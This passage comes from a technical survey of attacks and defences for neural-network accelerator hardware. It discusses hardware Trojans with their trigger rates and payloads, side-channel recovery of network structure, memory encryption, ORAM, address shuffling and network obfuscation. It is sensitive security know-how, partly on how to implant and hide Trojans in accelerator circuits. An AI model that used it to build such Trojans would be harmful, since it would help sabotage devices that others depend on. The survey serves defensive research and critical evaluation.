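The difference is partly due to the ranges they chose, 1,833 to 1,943 and −1,906 to −1,746. If the inner edges of these ranges are three standard deviations from the mean, one standard deviation is about 597, so the ranges cover only a small part of the distance from three to four standard deviations. They would contain about 0.14% of the values, and 84 independent values would still trigger the Trojan on 11% of images. But the values in a layer are probably not independent. An unusual image may produce several extreme values at once, which would concentrate the triggers in fewer images.

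Even 2% is a high rate for a Trojan that has to stay hidden. A camera that processes 30 images a second would set it off about every 1.7 seconds. Ordinary images triggered the memory-controller Trojan only 0.02% of the time, which might still be noticeable.

An owner who measures only overall accuracy might miss the attack. A network that was 99% accurate would drop to about 97%, and the owner could attribute the loss to the lower-precision arithmetic that accelerators commonly use. In the commercial accelerator that Warnecke and colleagues tampered with, lower precision alone reduced accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%.

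The attack is much easier to detect if the owner compares each of the circuit's answers with the original software's answer for the same image. The probability that N test images contain no trigger is 0.98ᴺ, which is 13% for 100 images and 1% for 228. A few hundred images should therefore be enough, provided the contractor has not seen them. The contractor could choose a trigger range that avoids the supplied validation images.

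The owner might still mistake the error for a random fault. The Trojan replaces the image that follows the one that triggered it, so if the owner runs the misclassified image again on its own, the circuit will probably classify it correctly.

### SoWaF: the right weights in the wrong order

A customer can make the contractor's attack harder by withholding part of the network. In *SoWaF*, Odetola and Hasan (2021) assume the customer keeps the first and last layers, so the contractor sees neither the input images nor the final answers. To test the circuit, the contractor receives sample data for the layers in the contract and can record the feature maps those layers produce.

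The attacker picks one position in one channel of a feature map, and a range that the value there rarely enters. When the value enters that range, the Trojan reorders the weight channels in a convolutional layer. Pooling layers have no weights, so there the Trojan reorders the output channels.

The order of the weights affects a layer's output. Suppose a layer computes 0.9a − 0.8b from two channels, and for some image a = 1 and b = 0, so the result is 0.9. Swapping the weights gives −0.8a + 0.9b, which equals −0.8, and a ReLU would turn that into zero. Both weights still have their original values, so a check that only looks for altered values would miss the swap.

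In a preliminary test, Odetola and Hasan shuffled the weights of one convolution with a 12×12 input and three channels. The shuffle changed 72% of the output values by more than 95%. They then implemented five versions of the Trojan in LeNet and five in a LeNet variant for CIFAR-10, each attacking one of three convolutional or two pooling layers.

The amount of extra hardware depended strongly on which layer was attacked. Attacking the first convolution or either pooling layer added less than 2% to the look-up tables and required no additional memory blocks. Attacking the second convolution increased the number of memory blocks by 26% in LeNet and 34% in the CIFAR-10 network. For the third convolution, which has the most channels, the increases were 285% and 169%, although the number of look-up tables fell. Odetola and Hasan mention the additional memory in their abstract but don't give the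 amount there. They conclude that an attacker who wants to avoid notice would do better to target the first convolution or a pooling layer.

One of those three, the attack on the first convolution, contradicts their own assumptions, because the contractor never receives the first layers. They also used this version to illustrate the trigger rate. It triggered on five to nine images in each of five sets of 200 (2.5% to 4.5%), and they report that the other versions behaved similarly.

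Odetola and Hasan define the attack's effectiveness as its trigger rate and do not report how often the shuffled networks gave wrong answers. The convolution test suggests that large errors are likely, but it doesn't show how many would change the final classification.

### FeSHI: rare values in part of a network

*FeSHI* (Odetola, Khalid and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to a network that a customer has split among several small devices, with circuits from different contractors. As in *SoWaF*, the malicious contractor has only some of the middle layers.

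They argue that feature maps follow a Gaussian distribution because the weights and inputs do. This derivation is weak, since the product of two Gaussian values is not Gaussian, and training moves the weights away from their random starting values. But a sum of many products can still be roughly bell-shaped, and their histograms for LeNet look close to Gaussian. The attack doesn't depend on the exact shape, because the contractor can count how often a value falls within a range.

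The number of samples the contractor needs is more important. Odetola and colleagues took 1,000 images as a baseline and divided them into smaller sets. With sets of 100, the points three standard deviations from the mean moved by at most 2.5% for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 3.6% for CIFAR-10. Even small errors in these points matter, because about 1.5 times as many values lie beyond a boundary that is 4% too close to the mean.

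They tested three versions of the trigger, which checked every value in a feature map, only one channel, or only one position. The table shows how often each version fired on LeNet's first convolution. The last column gives the number of firings that the formula above would predict for the full range between three and four standard deviations.

| Values checked | Triggers per 200 images | Prediction from the formula |
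|---|---|---|
| 3,456 (whole layer) | 10 to 20 | 200 |
| 576 (one channel) | 4 to 15 | 156 |
| 1 (one position) | 0 to 5 | 0.5 |

So standard deviations alone do not make the trigger rare. In a layer with 3,456 independent values, the full range would trigger the Trojan on nearly every image. Odetola and colleagues avoided this by testing each candidate range on the validation data and rejecting those that triggered too often, aiming to keep the rate below 10%. To get 15 triggers in 200 images in the same layer, an attacker would need a range that contains about one value in 44,000. The full range contains over 100 times as many.

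A hundred images provide 345,600 values from this layer, of which about eight would fall in such a range, enough to roughly estimate the trigger rate. A single position provides only 100 values, so the contractor can hardly tell a range that triggers on 1% of images from one that never triggers. The version that checks the fewest values is therefore the hardest to notice, but its trigger rate is also the hardest for the attacker to predict.

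When the Trojan triggers, it sets some of the layer's values to zero. To reduce LeNet's accuracy by 10%, 50% or 90%, it had to zero 29%, 67% or 92% of the values in the first convolution, or 38%, 63% or 88% in the second. The memory-controller Trojan needed only 30% to ruin ResNet, but it damaged every convolutional layer, whereas *FeSHI* damages only one.

An owner who measures the device's accuracy would see it fall. If the whole-layer version triggers on 5% to 10% of images and nearly always causes an error, accuracy falls by up to about 10 percentage points.

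The abstract gives an increase of up to 2% in look-up tables, but the detailed results for LeNet range from 5% to 6.8%. Checking one value instead of 3,456 in the first convolution saves only 203 look-up tables out of more than 41,000, so most of the increase must come from something other than the comparisons, probably the payload. Inference time depends more on the number of values checked. It rose by 7.2% when the Trojan checked the whole layer and by 2.4% when it checked one position.

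A customer might not notice these increases, because the contractor supplies the only version of the circuit. The design software may also cause small differences. In one set of results for the CIFAR-10 network, the compromised circuit has exactly as many look-up tables and flip-flops (one-bit storage elements) as the original, although a Trojan has to take up some space.

### What each attacker has to know

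The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker supplies and knows:

| | Memory-controller Trojan | Input Interception Attack | *SoWaF* and *FeSHI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part supplied | Memory controller | Circuit for the whole network | Circuit for some layers |
| Knowledge of the network | None | Structure, weights and validation images | The assigned layers and sample feature maps |
| Evidence used by the trigger | Read and write counts, then image data | Values in one layer | Values in one layer |
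| Choice of moment | Attacker shows an image | Chance | Chance |
| Triggers on ordinary images | 0.02%, or none with a second check | 2% | Up to 10% |

In a comparison of attacks, Odetola and Hasan correctly record that the memory-controller Trojan needs neither the full structure of the network nor changes to the weights. But *FeSHI*, published the same year, lists both as requirements in its own comparison.

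The attacks by Odetola's group cause errors at random, so they are more like a defect that makes a product unreliable than a way to make a device fail at a chosen moment. They also apply to one customer's network, while the same memory controller could go into many products.

The Trojan by Warnecke and colleagues, presented at the security conference ACSAC in 2024, combines some features of both. The attacker does not need to know the network until the device is in use, and can choose when to trigger the Trojan by showing the device an image with the right pattern. The Trojan uses memory addresses to recognise which data the accelerator is about to load, then replaces a few weights inside the chip.

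With 30 weights replaced, 0.069% of the total, the attack succeeded 78% of the time on the actual hardware. Replacing more raised this to 83% at most. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%, as on the untampered accelerator, and inference took no longer. The evidence for this attack is better than for the Trojans of Odetola's group because it includes the success rate on a commercial design.

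### Withholding information from the contractor

*A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) divides Trojans into five classes by where they originate: the training data, the model, a software library, individual neurons or the hardware. Checks on the first four do not reveal a hardware Trojan, because the data and the stored model are unaltered. Defences against hardware Trojans therefore either limit what the contractor knows or examine the finished circuit.

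In the 2019 paper, Odetola and colleagues suggest that the customer randomly scale the pixels of the validation images. The circuit should still match the software on these images, so they remain useful for testing. But the contractor would see the wrong distribution of values, and might choose a trigger that never occurs in use, or one that occurs so often that the customer notices.

This works poorly if the customer multiplies a whole image by one factor. A convolution without a bias is linear, so for an image A, weights B and a factor r,

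(r × A) ∗ B = r × (A ∗ B)

where ∗ stands for convolution. With r = 0.5, every output is half its normal value and the shape of the distribution stays the same. If the brightest pixel is 128 in images that would normally reach 255, the contractor can guess the factor and reverse it. Scaling each pixel by a different factor would hide more.

In either case, a contractor who has the whole network can feed it other images. Pictures of digits and traffic signs are easy to find, so altering the validation images would offer little protection for common tasks. Altering the validation data should work better if the contractor has only the middle layers, because these take feature maps as input, and the contractor can't produce suitable ones without the earlier layers. Odetola and colleagues recommend this in *FeSHI*, with test feature maps unrelated to the real ones. Neither paper tests the defence.

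The 2019 paper also proposes dividing the layers among unrelated contractors so that none of them can design an effective Trojan. *SoWaF* and *FeSHI* partly answer this defence by showing that a contractor with a few layers can still create a trigger and damage a feature map. The division does prevent a contractor without the first layer from replacing the input image, and it makes the damage's effect on the final answer harder to predict.

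Another drawback of dividing the work is that it involves more companies that could be malicious. If each of five contractors had an independent 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one was dishonest would be 4.9%.

### Testing and formal verification

Comparing outputs with a reference can detect Trojans that trigger often, but not those triggered only by rare events. *FINN-Tro* (2026) makes this point about FINN, an open-source compiler that generates FPGA accelerators from trained networks. FINN checks its circuits mainly by simulating them at certain steps and comparing an output with the expected one. The researchers argue that this check cannot find a Trojan that depends on both timing and specific inputs. They evaluated six attack configurations on two small networks. Their argument holds for rare triggers, but a comparison over a few hundred images would probably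 expose the Input Interception Attack.

The customer can improve the odds of triggering the Trojan by testing inputs that produce extreme values. This should work against the basic version of *FeSHI*, which always responds to the same range of values. Odetola and colleagues therefore designed a second version with five ranges, only one of which is active for each image. A test value in one of these ranges would trigger the Trojan about one time in five, so the customer would need more tests.

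This approach fails against the Trojan by Warnecke and colleagues, because ordinary extreme inputs do not contain the attacker's pattern. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the accelerator's answers with those of the same low-precision network in software. A difference would show that something was wrong, but not what the pattern was. They also suggest changing the order in which the accelerator receives the weights, so that the Trojan could no longer find the right ones to replace. The Trojan would still be in the chip, undetected.

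Formal verification does not require guessing the trigger. One such method, model checking, uses software to examine every state a circuit can reach instead of sampling inputs. *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, applies it to a digit recogniser with two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

Odetola and colleagues built five Trojans that activated a preset delay after a particular sequence of inputs. Four of them sent the wrong data to the convolution unit. The mildest of these reduced accuracy from 99.64% to 96.96%, and the most damaging, which replaced the weights, reduced it to 6.32%. The fifth copied the network's weights to the output and left accuracy unchanged. Seven days of random simulation did not trigger the Trojans.

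Chen and colleagues then used a commercial verification tool to check that data for the convolution unit came from its assigned memory, and that stored weights could not reach the circuit's output without passing through the convolution unit. Each Trojan added a path that broke one of these rules. The tool found all five Trojans, in 0.3 seconds on average.

The speed is impressive, but the researchers had designed the Trojans themselves and knew which paths to look for. The first rule would probably detect the Input Interception Attack if the customer also applied it to the input image, because the substitute image comes from a separate memory. It would not detect *SoWaF*, which uses the right weights from the right memory in the wrong order. To detect that attack, the customer would need a rule that specifies which weight belongs to which channel. Chen and colleagues wrote rules for the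 correctness of each operation, but they did so by hand for a small design, and a large accelerator would need many more.

The customer also needs a readable description of the circuit. In *SoWaF* and *FeSHI*, the contractor delivers the file that configures an FPGA, called a bitstream, and this file is hard to translate back into a design. If the contractor verifies the circuit instead, it can falsify the result. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that the only practical way to find their Trojan is to reverse-engineer the circuit. For a manufactured chip, that means photographing it layer by layer with an electron microscope and then recognising a malicious part in an unfamiliar design.

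### Tolerating a Trojan with redundant circuits

Another approach is to accept that an accelerator may contain a Trojan and limit the damage. Sun, Halak and Kazmierski (2025), in *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Network Accelerators*, duplicated only the parts where a Trojan would do the most harm. They assumed the attacker tampers with the design during chip integration or manufacturing and can alter only one processing element, a small unit that performs one kind of operation.

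To find the vulnerable parts, they placed Trojans in different layers of three traffic-sign classifiers. Without an attack, the classifiers were wrong on 4% to 9% of images. A Trojan in the final step, which selects the class with the highest score, made every answer wrong. One in an activation unit, which limits values to between 0 and 6, caused errors on 68% to 91% of images. One in the more important pooling units caused errors on 16% to 35%. Trojans in convolutional and fully connected layers had little effect.

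The last result may be due more to the Trojans than to the layers. The convolution Trojan only reduced a multiplier's precision, while the pooling Trojan selected the smallest value instead of the largest. *FeSHI* showed that a Trojan can do great damage in a convolutional layer if it zeroes enough values, although that Trojan affects much more than one processing element.

Sun and colleagues tested two defences. The first uses three copies of each vulnerable element and takes the majority result, which corrects an error immediately. It increased the accelerator's area by 6% to 10%, compared with 99% for protecting every element this way.

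The second defence adds two trusted elements of each type, which repeat the work of one regular element at a time. If the regular element's output differs from theirs, the accelerator replaces it with a spare. The defence increased the area by only about 0.3%, but the accelerator can give wrong results until the check reaches the compromised element. A full round of checks took between 52 and 148 clock cycles, far less than the time needed to classify an image.

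Sun and colleagues measured the remaining errors on the assumption that an attacker who knew about the defences would choose an unprotected part, or one where an attack did less harm. Across the three classifiers, the worst attack they considered caused errors on 9% to 14% of images with the first defence and 5% to 14% with the second, compared with 100% without protection.

These results apply only to an attacker who can change one element. If the attacker alters an element and one of its two copies, the altered two can outvote the third. The defences also do not stop a Trojan that leaks data without changing the computed results. Sun and colleagues exclude attackers who supply the original design, and recommend getting that design only from trustworthy suppliers.

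That exclusion applies to the contractors in the work of Odetola's group. If a contractor designs a malicious element and the accelerator contains three copies of it, all three may give the same wrong answer. Redundancy would also fail to detect the Input Interception Attack, because every copy would correctly process the wrong image.

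## 2018–2022: encrypting contents and hiding addresses

Encryption prevents anyone with access to the memory bus from reading the weights directly, but it does not stop the 2018 structure attack. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers reduced the overhead of encryption enough to make it practical for accelerators. Hiding the addresses added much more overhead, so several groups tried to hide only some of them, or to change the network that the addresses reveal.

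### Counters from the schedule

Secure processors commonly encrypt memory in counter mode. The processor joins a block's physical address PA to a version number VN, encrypts the result with the AES cipher under a secret key k, and combines the output with the data U:

V = U ⊕ AES_k(PA ‖ VN)

V is the encrypted block written to memory, ‖ joins two numbers, and ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit. The version number has to change every time the processor writes to the same address. Otherwise, an observer could XOR the old and new blocks and get U₁ ⊕ U₂, because the AES output would cancel out.

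To decrypt a block, the processor needs the version number it used when writing it. An ordinary program may write to any address any number of times, so the processor has to store these numbers in memory. Intel's SGX, for example, uses a 56-bit version number for every 64-byte block (Hua, Umar and colleagues, *MgX*, 2020). These numbers add about 11% to storage and traffic.

To detect tampering, the processor also stores an authentication code with each block. An attacker could still replace a block with an older copy, together with its old version number and code. To prevent this replay attack, processors arrange the codes in a tree and keep its root on the chip. Checking the tree requires additional memory accesses.

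An accelerator can avoid most of this work because its schedule determines when it writes. In MgX, the accelerator makes a version number by joining a count of its inputs to the layer number. When it writes layer 5's output for the thousandth image, it uses 1,000 ‖ 5, which it has never used before at that address. When the next layer reads the feature map, the accelerator recomputes this number. The weights share one version number, which changes only when the owner loads new weights. With 8 bits for the layer and 56 for the input, the accelerator can process 2⁵⁶ inputs before it needs a new key.

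Since the version numbers never leave the chip, an attacker cannot replay them, and the accelerator doesn't need the tree. It still stores authentication codes, but each can cover a larger block. For the 200,704-byte feature map in the earlier example, a processor would store 25,088 bytes of codes (8 bytes per block) and 21,952 bytes of version numbers, not counting the tree. With version numbers on chip and one code for every 512 bytes, the total falls to 3,136 bytes.

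In simulations of an open-source accelerator, MgX slowed inference by less than 1%, compared with 20–30% for general-purpose protection. The same group's GuardNN also works when the host processor that schedules the accelerator is malicious. The host supplies the version numbers for reading feature maps, but a wrong number makes the accelerator decrypt the data into nonsense without revealing anything.

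Hua and colleagues' prototype of GuardNN, which had no integrity checks, slowed four image classifiers by 0.2% to 3.1%. In their simulation of a larger accelerator with integrity checks, memory traffic during inference rose by an average of 2.4%, compared with 35.3% under conventional protection. They give the average slowdown as "1.05%", but this is probably a misprint for 1.05 times, or 5%, since they report a 5% slowdown for VGG-16 elsewhere. Conventional protection slowed inference by 25%. They describe TNPU, another 2022 design, as similar and also having no integrity tree.

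### What encryption leaves visible

MgX and GuardNN both treat the network's structure as public. GuardNN claims that, for a given network without dynamic pruning (skipping work according to the input, for example by leaving out zeros), neither the memory access pattern nor the timing depends on the inputs or weights. This protects a user who sends private photographs to a known network, but not an owner who wants to keep the network's design secret.

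Two of GuardNN's designers, Hua and Suh, had devised the 2018 structure attack, so they knew what GuardNN left exposed. Even so, the paper describes GuardNN as "secure against memory and timing side-channels" immediately after mentioning attacks that recover structure. A reader could easily conclude that GuardNN prevents those attacks, but they rely on a fixed access pattern, which GuardNN has.

MgX also supports dynamic pruning, because skipping a write does not reuse a version number. However, the number of accesses then depends on the image. Hua and colleagues counted feature-map accesses for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with several pruning methods. With one format for storing only the non-zero values, the count ranged from 1.94 to 2.24 million per image, a difference of 16%. When they pruned whole channels instead, the count ranged only from 1.80 to 1.83 million.

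In MgX's example code for a pruned layer, the accelerator writes only positive results, which is the behaviour the 2018 weight attack exploits. An attacker who could choose the images might therefore recover ratios between weights and biases, even though MgX encrypts both. The attack would not break the encryption, but it would reveal information about the weights, which are among the secrets MgX is meant to protect.

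### Path ORAM

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides which data a program uses by moving the data after every access. *Path ORAM* (Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) describes a version simple enough to build in hardware. *Revisiting Definitional Foundations of Oblivious RAM for Secure Processor Implementations* (2017) calls Path ORAM the most efficient scheme for a processor with little storage of its own.

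Path ORAM keeps the data in DRAM as a binary tree. Each node, called a bucket, has room for a few blocks of data, typically four. A trusted controller on the chip fills empty spaces with dummy blocks, which look like real ones once encrypted. It also keeps a position map that assigns each block to a random leaf. A block is always either on the path from the root to its leaf or in a small on-chip store called the stash.

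To read or write a block, the controller takes four steps:

1. It looks up the block's leaf and assigns the block to a new random leaf.
2. It reads every bucket on the path to the old leaf and puts the real blocks in the stash.
3. It gives the requested block to the processor, or replaces its contents if this is a write.
4. It encrypts the blocks afresh and writes the path back. Each block goes as near to the leaves as it can while staying on the path to its own leaf. Blocks that don't fit remain in the stash.

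If an accelerator reads the same weights twice, an observer sees it access two independent random paths. Reads also look the same as writes, so the observer cannot find layer boundaries by matching reads with earlier writes. The memory Trojan of Zhao and colleagues would measure a read/write ratio of 1 in every layer if the ORAM controller was separate from the compromised memory controller.

The cost follows from the height of the tree. VGG-16's 138 million weights, at one byte each, fill slightly more than 2²¹ blocks of 64 bytes, so suppose the tree has to hold 2²² blocks. It has 2²² leaves and therefore 23 levels. With four blocks per bucket, one access reads 4 × 23 = 92 blocks and writes another 92, or 184 in total. (Stefanov and colleagues found in their experiments that a tree with one level fewer was sufficient, which would reduce this to 176.)

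The convolution in the worked example needs 6,848 memory accesses. With Path ORAM it would transfer about 1.26 million blocks, or 81 MB instead of 0.44 MB. The accelerator could save some traffic by keeping the top of the tree on chip, since every path passes through it. But the top ten levels would fill 262 KB, most or all of a typical accelerator's buffer, and each access would still transfer 104 blocks.

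The position map needs 22 bits for each of the 2²² blocks, or 11 MiB in total. A controller without that much storage can put the map in a second, smaller ORAM, and that ORAM's map in a third. Each request then requires access to all three ORAMs.

Zhao and colleagues considered this much traffic impractical for an accelerator. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava reached the same conclusion in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2019, also titled *Neural ORAM*), noting that the speed of a neural network in hardware depends mostly on how many memory accesses it makes. *NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) cites an approximately tenfold increase in running time from earlier work on ORAM. This is far less than 184 times, presumably because the programs in that work spent only part of their time waiting for memory.

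Stefanov and colleagues guarantee only that ORAM makes two sequences with the same number of requests look alike, and their guarantee doesn't cover information in the timing. An observer could still count the requests in a whole inference or notice when they come faster. The bandwidth attack of Banerjee and colleagues might therefore still find layers, unless the accelerator also kept its traffic constant.

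### Shuffling the addresses near layer boundaries

Liu and colleagues proposed an alternative to ORAM that needs fewer memory accesses, based on oblivious shuffling. In the simplest kind of shuffle, the accelerator reads an array into the chip in order, rearranges and encrypts the values, and writes them back in order of address. An observer sees the same reads and writes whatever the rearrangement, so can't tell where any value went. The accelerator can then use each value with a single access. For N values that it needs once each, the total number of accesses grows in proportion to N, compared with N × log N for ORAM.

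Shuffling everything would still be expensive, so they shuffle only the addresses that the accelerator uses around each layer boundary. The observer can recognise a shuffle and knows that the boundary is nearby, but not exactly where. The defence also does two other things:

- It scatters all the data across memory once, when the owner compiles the network, so that a layer's values no longer occupy consecutive addresses. This adds no accesses during inference.
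- It adds dummy accesses until the accelerator has both read and written every address in a shuffled group. The observer then sees only an upper limit on the number of real reads and writes there.

The defence was tested in simulation on four small image networks with four to eight layers. The attacker used a version of the 2018 structure attack and knew how the defence worked, a more demanding test than many defences face. Without protection, the attack left between one and eight candidate structures. The full defence increased the number of candidates by many orders of magnitude, and the chart for the deepest network uses a scale that goes up to 10²⁰.

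The table gives the additional memory accesses. Liu and colleagues did not measure running time.

| Maximum addresses per shuffle | Average of four networks | Five-layer network | Eight-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.5% | 9.3% | 1.8% |
| 128 | 11.2% | 26.4% | 3.1% |
| 256 | 16.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| 512 | 39.3% | 87.6% | 17.4% |

The eight-layer network has the lower overhead because each shuffle covers a smaller part of its layers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the defence scales well, but a shuffle that covers a smaller part of a layer also hides less of it. In AlexNet's second layer, the accelerator writes 43,264 values. If each shuffle covers 512 addresses, at most 1,024 of these writes fall within the shuffles at the layer's two ends. All the writes between them are real, so an attacker could find the size of the output to within 2.4%. For a 13×13 output, this leaves six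 or seven possible numbers of channels, and 256 would be the obvious guess. The number of candidate structures therefore probably overstates how well the defence would protect a larger network.

### Altering the network

NeurObfuscator, the compiler-based tool of Li, He and colleagues, doesn't hide addresses. It alters the network so that an accurate trace leads the attacker to the wrong structure. Each alteration leaves the result unchanged. For example, the tool can add a layer whose weights are all zero and add its output to the existing feature map:

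0 ∗ x + x = x

The tool can also duplicate a channel, a, so that the trace shows a wider layer. If the next layer multiplied a by w, it can now multiply each copy by w/2, and the result is the same because (w/2)a + (w/2)a = wa. The tool can also surround a small filter with zeros to make it look larger, or change how the compiler divides a layer into tiles, which alters the memory traffic without changing the network.

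These changes can slow the network considerably. Li and colleagues found that splitting a convolution into two parallel parts made that layer 21% to 27% slower, and inserting a layer of zeros made it 70% to 130% slower. The tool therefore searches for the combination of changes that most misleads the attacker within a time limit the user sets. On ResNet-18, it caused 44 layer errors while making inference only 2% slower. In a separate test on one layer, it made a convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels look like one with 207 and 93, also with a 2% slowdown.

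The predictors in those tests had been trained only on unaltered networks. Ahmadi and colleagues tested an attacker who also had a copy of the tool, which is public.

Their attack, NeuroUnlock, treats undoing the alterations as a translation problem. The attacker generates random networks, alters them with the tool and records their traces on the same kind of GPU as the victim's. A DeepSniffer-style predictor recovers the altered list of layers from each trace. A second model, borrowed from machine translation, learns to turn the altered list into the original one, treating each layer and its dimensions like a word in a sentence. Ahmadi and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the dimensions of the altered layers, so the results apply only to undoing the alterations.

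They also designed a defence called ReDLock, which randomly selects alterations for each layer, makes 20 versions of the network and keeps the one that misleads the predictor most. The table shows the layer error rates.

| Defence | Test networks | Before NeuroUnlock | After NeuroUnlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 200 random networks | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| NeurObfuscator | four VGGs and ResNets | 0.64 | 0.31 |
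| ReDLock | 200 random networks | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| ReDLock | four VGGs and ResNets | 0.74 | 0.64 |

NeuroUnlock removes between half and two-thirds of the errors that NeurObfuscator causes. NeurObfuscator searches for the best alterations, so it tends to choose similar ones in similar situations, and the attacker can learn them. ReDLock's random alterations are harder to reverse but slow inference more. On the four known networks, inference took twice as long with ReDLock and 1.37 times as long with NeurObfuscator. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that a safe defence needs an error rate of about 1 or more. Neither defence met that standard in their tests, even before NeuroUnlock was applied.

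NeuroUnlock then used the recovered structure of VGG-11 to design adversarial inputs, which fooled the original network 75% of the time. Inputs based on the altered structure succeeded only 0.3% of the time, and those based on the true structure 98%. Inputs based on ResNet-34, which anyone can download, succeeded 88% of the time, so for this victim an attacker would have done better by ignoring the trace and using that public network than by using NeuroUnlock.

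The figure was 0.3% because the copy with the altered structure never learned its task. Its accuracy stayed at about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, so an attacker would realise that something was wrong with the structure. Che and Wang object in *DNNCloak* that an altered network works as well as the original, so an attacker can steal the altered one instead. This is true of the finished network with its weights, but an attacker who recovers only the altered structure may not be able to train it, as happened here.

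### DNNCloak

Che and Wang's 2022 defence adds hardware to the accelerator. They argue that an accelerator needs to hide only the parts of the access pattern that attackers use, and they hide each part separately.

DNNCloak creates false layer boundaries by dividing a convolution into smaller sublayers. If it divides the worked convolution in two, the first sublayer processes half the input and writes 100,352 bytes. The second processes the other half, but also reads back the first sublayer's output, which it doesn't need for the calculation. The observer sees a read after a write and concludes that a new layer has begun. This read adds about 23% to the layer's traffic. DNNCloak offsets some of the added traffic by keeping part of each feature map in an extra buffer of 16 or 32 KB, which also disguises the map's size.

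Pooling layers access memory less often than convolutions (about 32 versus 95 accesses per millisecond in Che and Wang's tests), so DNNCloak adds dummy accesses to the pooling layers. It also replaces each address with one that a small circuit calculates from a secret key.

They recorded the memory accesses of four networks running on an ordinary processor and replayed them in a memory simulator. With all the measures that hide structure turned on, the networks took 26% more memory cycles on average. The paper's main result is a 14% reduction, but this comes from also pruning 40% of the weights. An unprotected accelerator could prune its weights too, so 26% is the fairer estimate of the overhead.

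DNNCloak leaves the weights unencrypted but rearranges them within each filter, encrypting only the information needed to restore the order. Che and Wang chose this design because full encryption took 59% more memory cycles in their simulation. GuardNN's much lower overhead suggests that an accelerator could encrypt all its weights with far less slowdown if it derived the version numbers from its schedule. The two groups simulated different systems, though, so their figures are not directly comparable.

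Che and Wang did not run a complete attack against DNNCloak. They calculated that, at its highest setting, DNNCloak would increase the number of possible structures for AlexNet from 24 to 1.28 × 10¹³. They also trained networks with the additional layers on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. Accuracy fell from 57.3% to 0.91%, about the same as guessing, but this only shows what happens if the attacker believes that every sublayer is a real layer.

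An attacker who knew about the defence would try to merge the sublayers. This may be fairly easy, because DNNCloak keeps a layer's filters on chip while it works through the sublayers. Only the first sublayer would read weights from memory, so each new set of weights would mark a real layer. If the filters were too large to stay on chip, the sublayers would read the same addresses again, which would also link them. The secret address mapping wouldn't prevent this if each address kept the same replacement throughout an inference.

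Che and Wang also argue that Liu and colleagues' shuffling defence doesn't hide reads after writes and would need a huge table to track the shuffled addresses. The first point is correct for most of a layer, although Liu and colleagues already assumed that the attacker could find the approximate boundary. The second seems mistaken, since Liu and colleagues' shuffle calculates each new address with a cipher, much as DNNCloak does.

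### Observing many runs

NeurObfuscator and ReDLock finish altering a network before its owner installs it, so every inference runs the same altered version. An attacker can average many runs to remove measurement noise, but will only get a clearer trace of the altered network. The risk would be greater if the owner altered the same network differently for each device, because an attacker could then compare the versions.

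Defences that make new random choices for each inference can become weaker with repetition. Suppose the accelerator of Liu and colleagues chose a new position for every shuffle each time it ran. The layer boundary would always fall within the shuffled period, so the attacker could look for the part that all the periods had in common. If each period lasts w clock cycles and starts at a random point up to w cycles before the boundary, the overlap after k runs is on average

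2w/(k + 1)

With w = 512, a hundred runs would reduce the uncertainty from 512 cycles to about 10. If the accelerator used the same positions every time, further runs would not reduce the uncertainty.

The same applies to the buffer in DNNCloak. If the accelerator held back a random amount of a feature map in each run, between 0 and 32 KB, the largest volume in a hundred runs would on average be about 324 bytes short of the true size. If it held back the same amount every time, the attacker would have to allow for an error of up to 32 KB, or 16% of the feature map in the worked example. False layer boundaries would also be easier to detect if their positions changed between runs, because the real ones would appear in the same places every time.

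Path ORAM does not have this weakness, even though it makes new random choices at every access. The leaf it reads is always independent of the block the accelerator requests, so an attacker learns nothing more about the addresses by collecting more traces.

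## 2023–2024: attacks on sparse and dataflow-based accelerators

Sparse and dataflow-based designs make accelerators more efficient and also change their memory traces. A sparse accelerator stores and processes only non-zero values, so its memory traffic no longer matches the volume implied by the layer dimensions. A dataflow-based accelerator passes values between its arithmetic units instead of fetching them again, so it makes far fewer reads than the number of multiplications in a layer would suggest. Researchers found ways to exploit both designs, even though these changes to the trace could be expected to hinder the 2018 structure attack.

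### Why compression breaks the equations

Pruning sets a trained network's least important weights, usually the smallest, to zero. If the owner prunes 90% of the 36,864 weights in the worked convolution, the accelerator stores about 3,686 non-zero weights and a record of their positions. One common format records the positions in a mask with one bit for each original weight, which takes 4,608 bytes. The observer sees a total of about 8,294 bytes. Dividing this total by the 64 input channels, as the 2018 equations require, gives F² × K = 129.6, which is not a whole number.

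Knowing that the layer had been pruned would not help the attacker much without knowing how many weights were removed. A layer of 3×3 filters with 90% zeros has as many non-zero weights as an otherwise identical layer of 5×5 filters with 96.4% zeros. The mask could still reveal the original size if the accelerator stored it in a separate block, because a 4,608-byte mask with one bit per weight corresponds to 36,864 weights. If the accelerator mixes masks and weights together, the attacker sees only their total size.

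An attacker who can choose the input images can exploit how the volume of a compressed feature map changes from one image to the next, even though the volume alone doesn't reveal the map's dimensions.

### The boundary effect

*HuffDuff* (Yang, Nair and Lis, ASPLOS 2023) recovers the structure of pruned networks from sparse accelerators. The attacker supplies images that are black except for one bright pixel, moves the pixel, and observes how the number of non-zero outputs changes. The pixel affects fewer outputs near the edge of the image because part of the filter's reach falls outside the feature map (the boundary effect).

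It is easiest to see in one dimension. Take an input of n values and a filter of 2k + 1 positive weights, with stride 1, no bias and enough padding to keep the output as long as the input. If only the input at position a is non-zero, the number of non-zero outputs is the smallest of

a + k, 2k + 1 and n − a + k + 1

The first expression applies near the left edge, the second in the middle and the third near the right edge. Shrivastava and Sarangi give the equivalent formula in *SparseLock*, where they reproduce the attack to test a defence against it.

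With eight inputs, three different filters give these counts:

| Position of the non-zero input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
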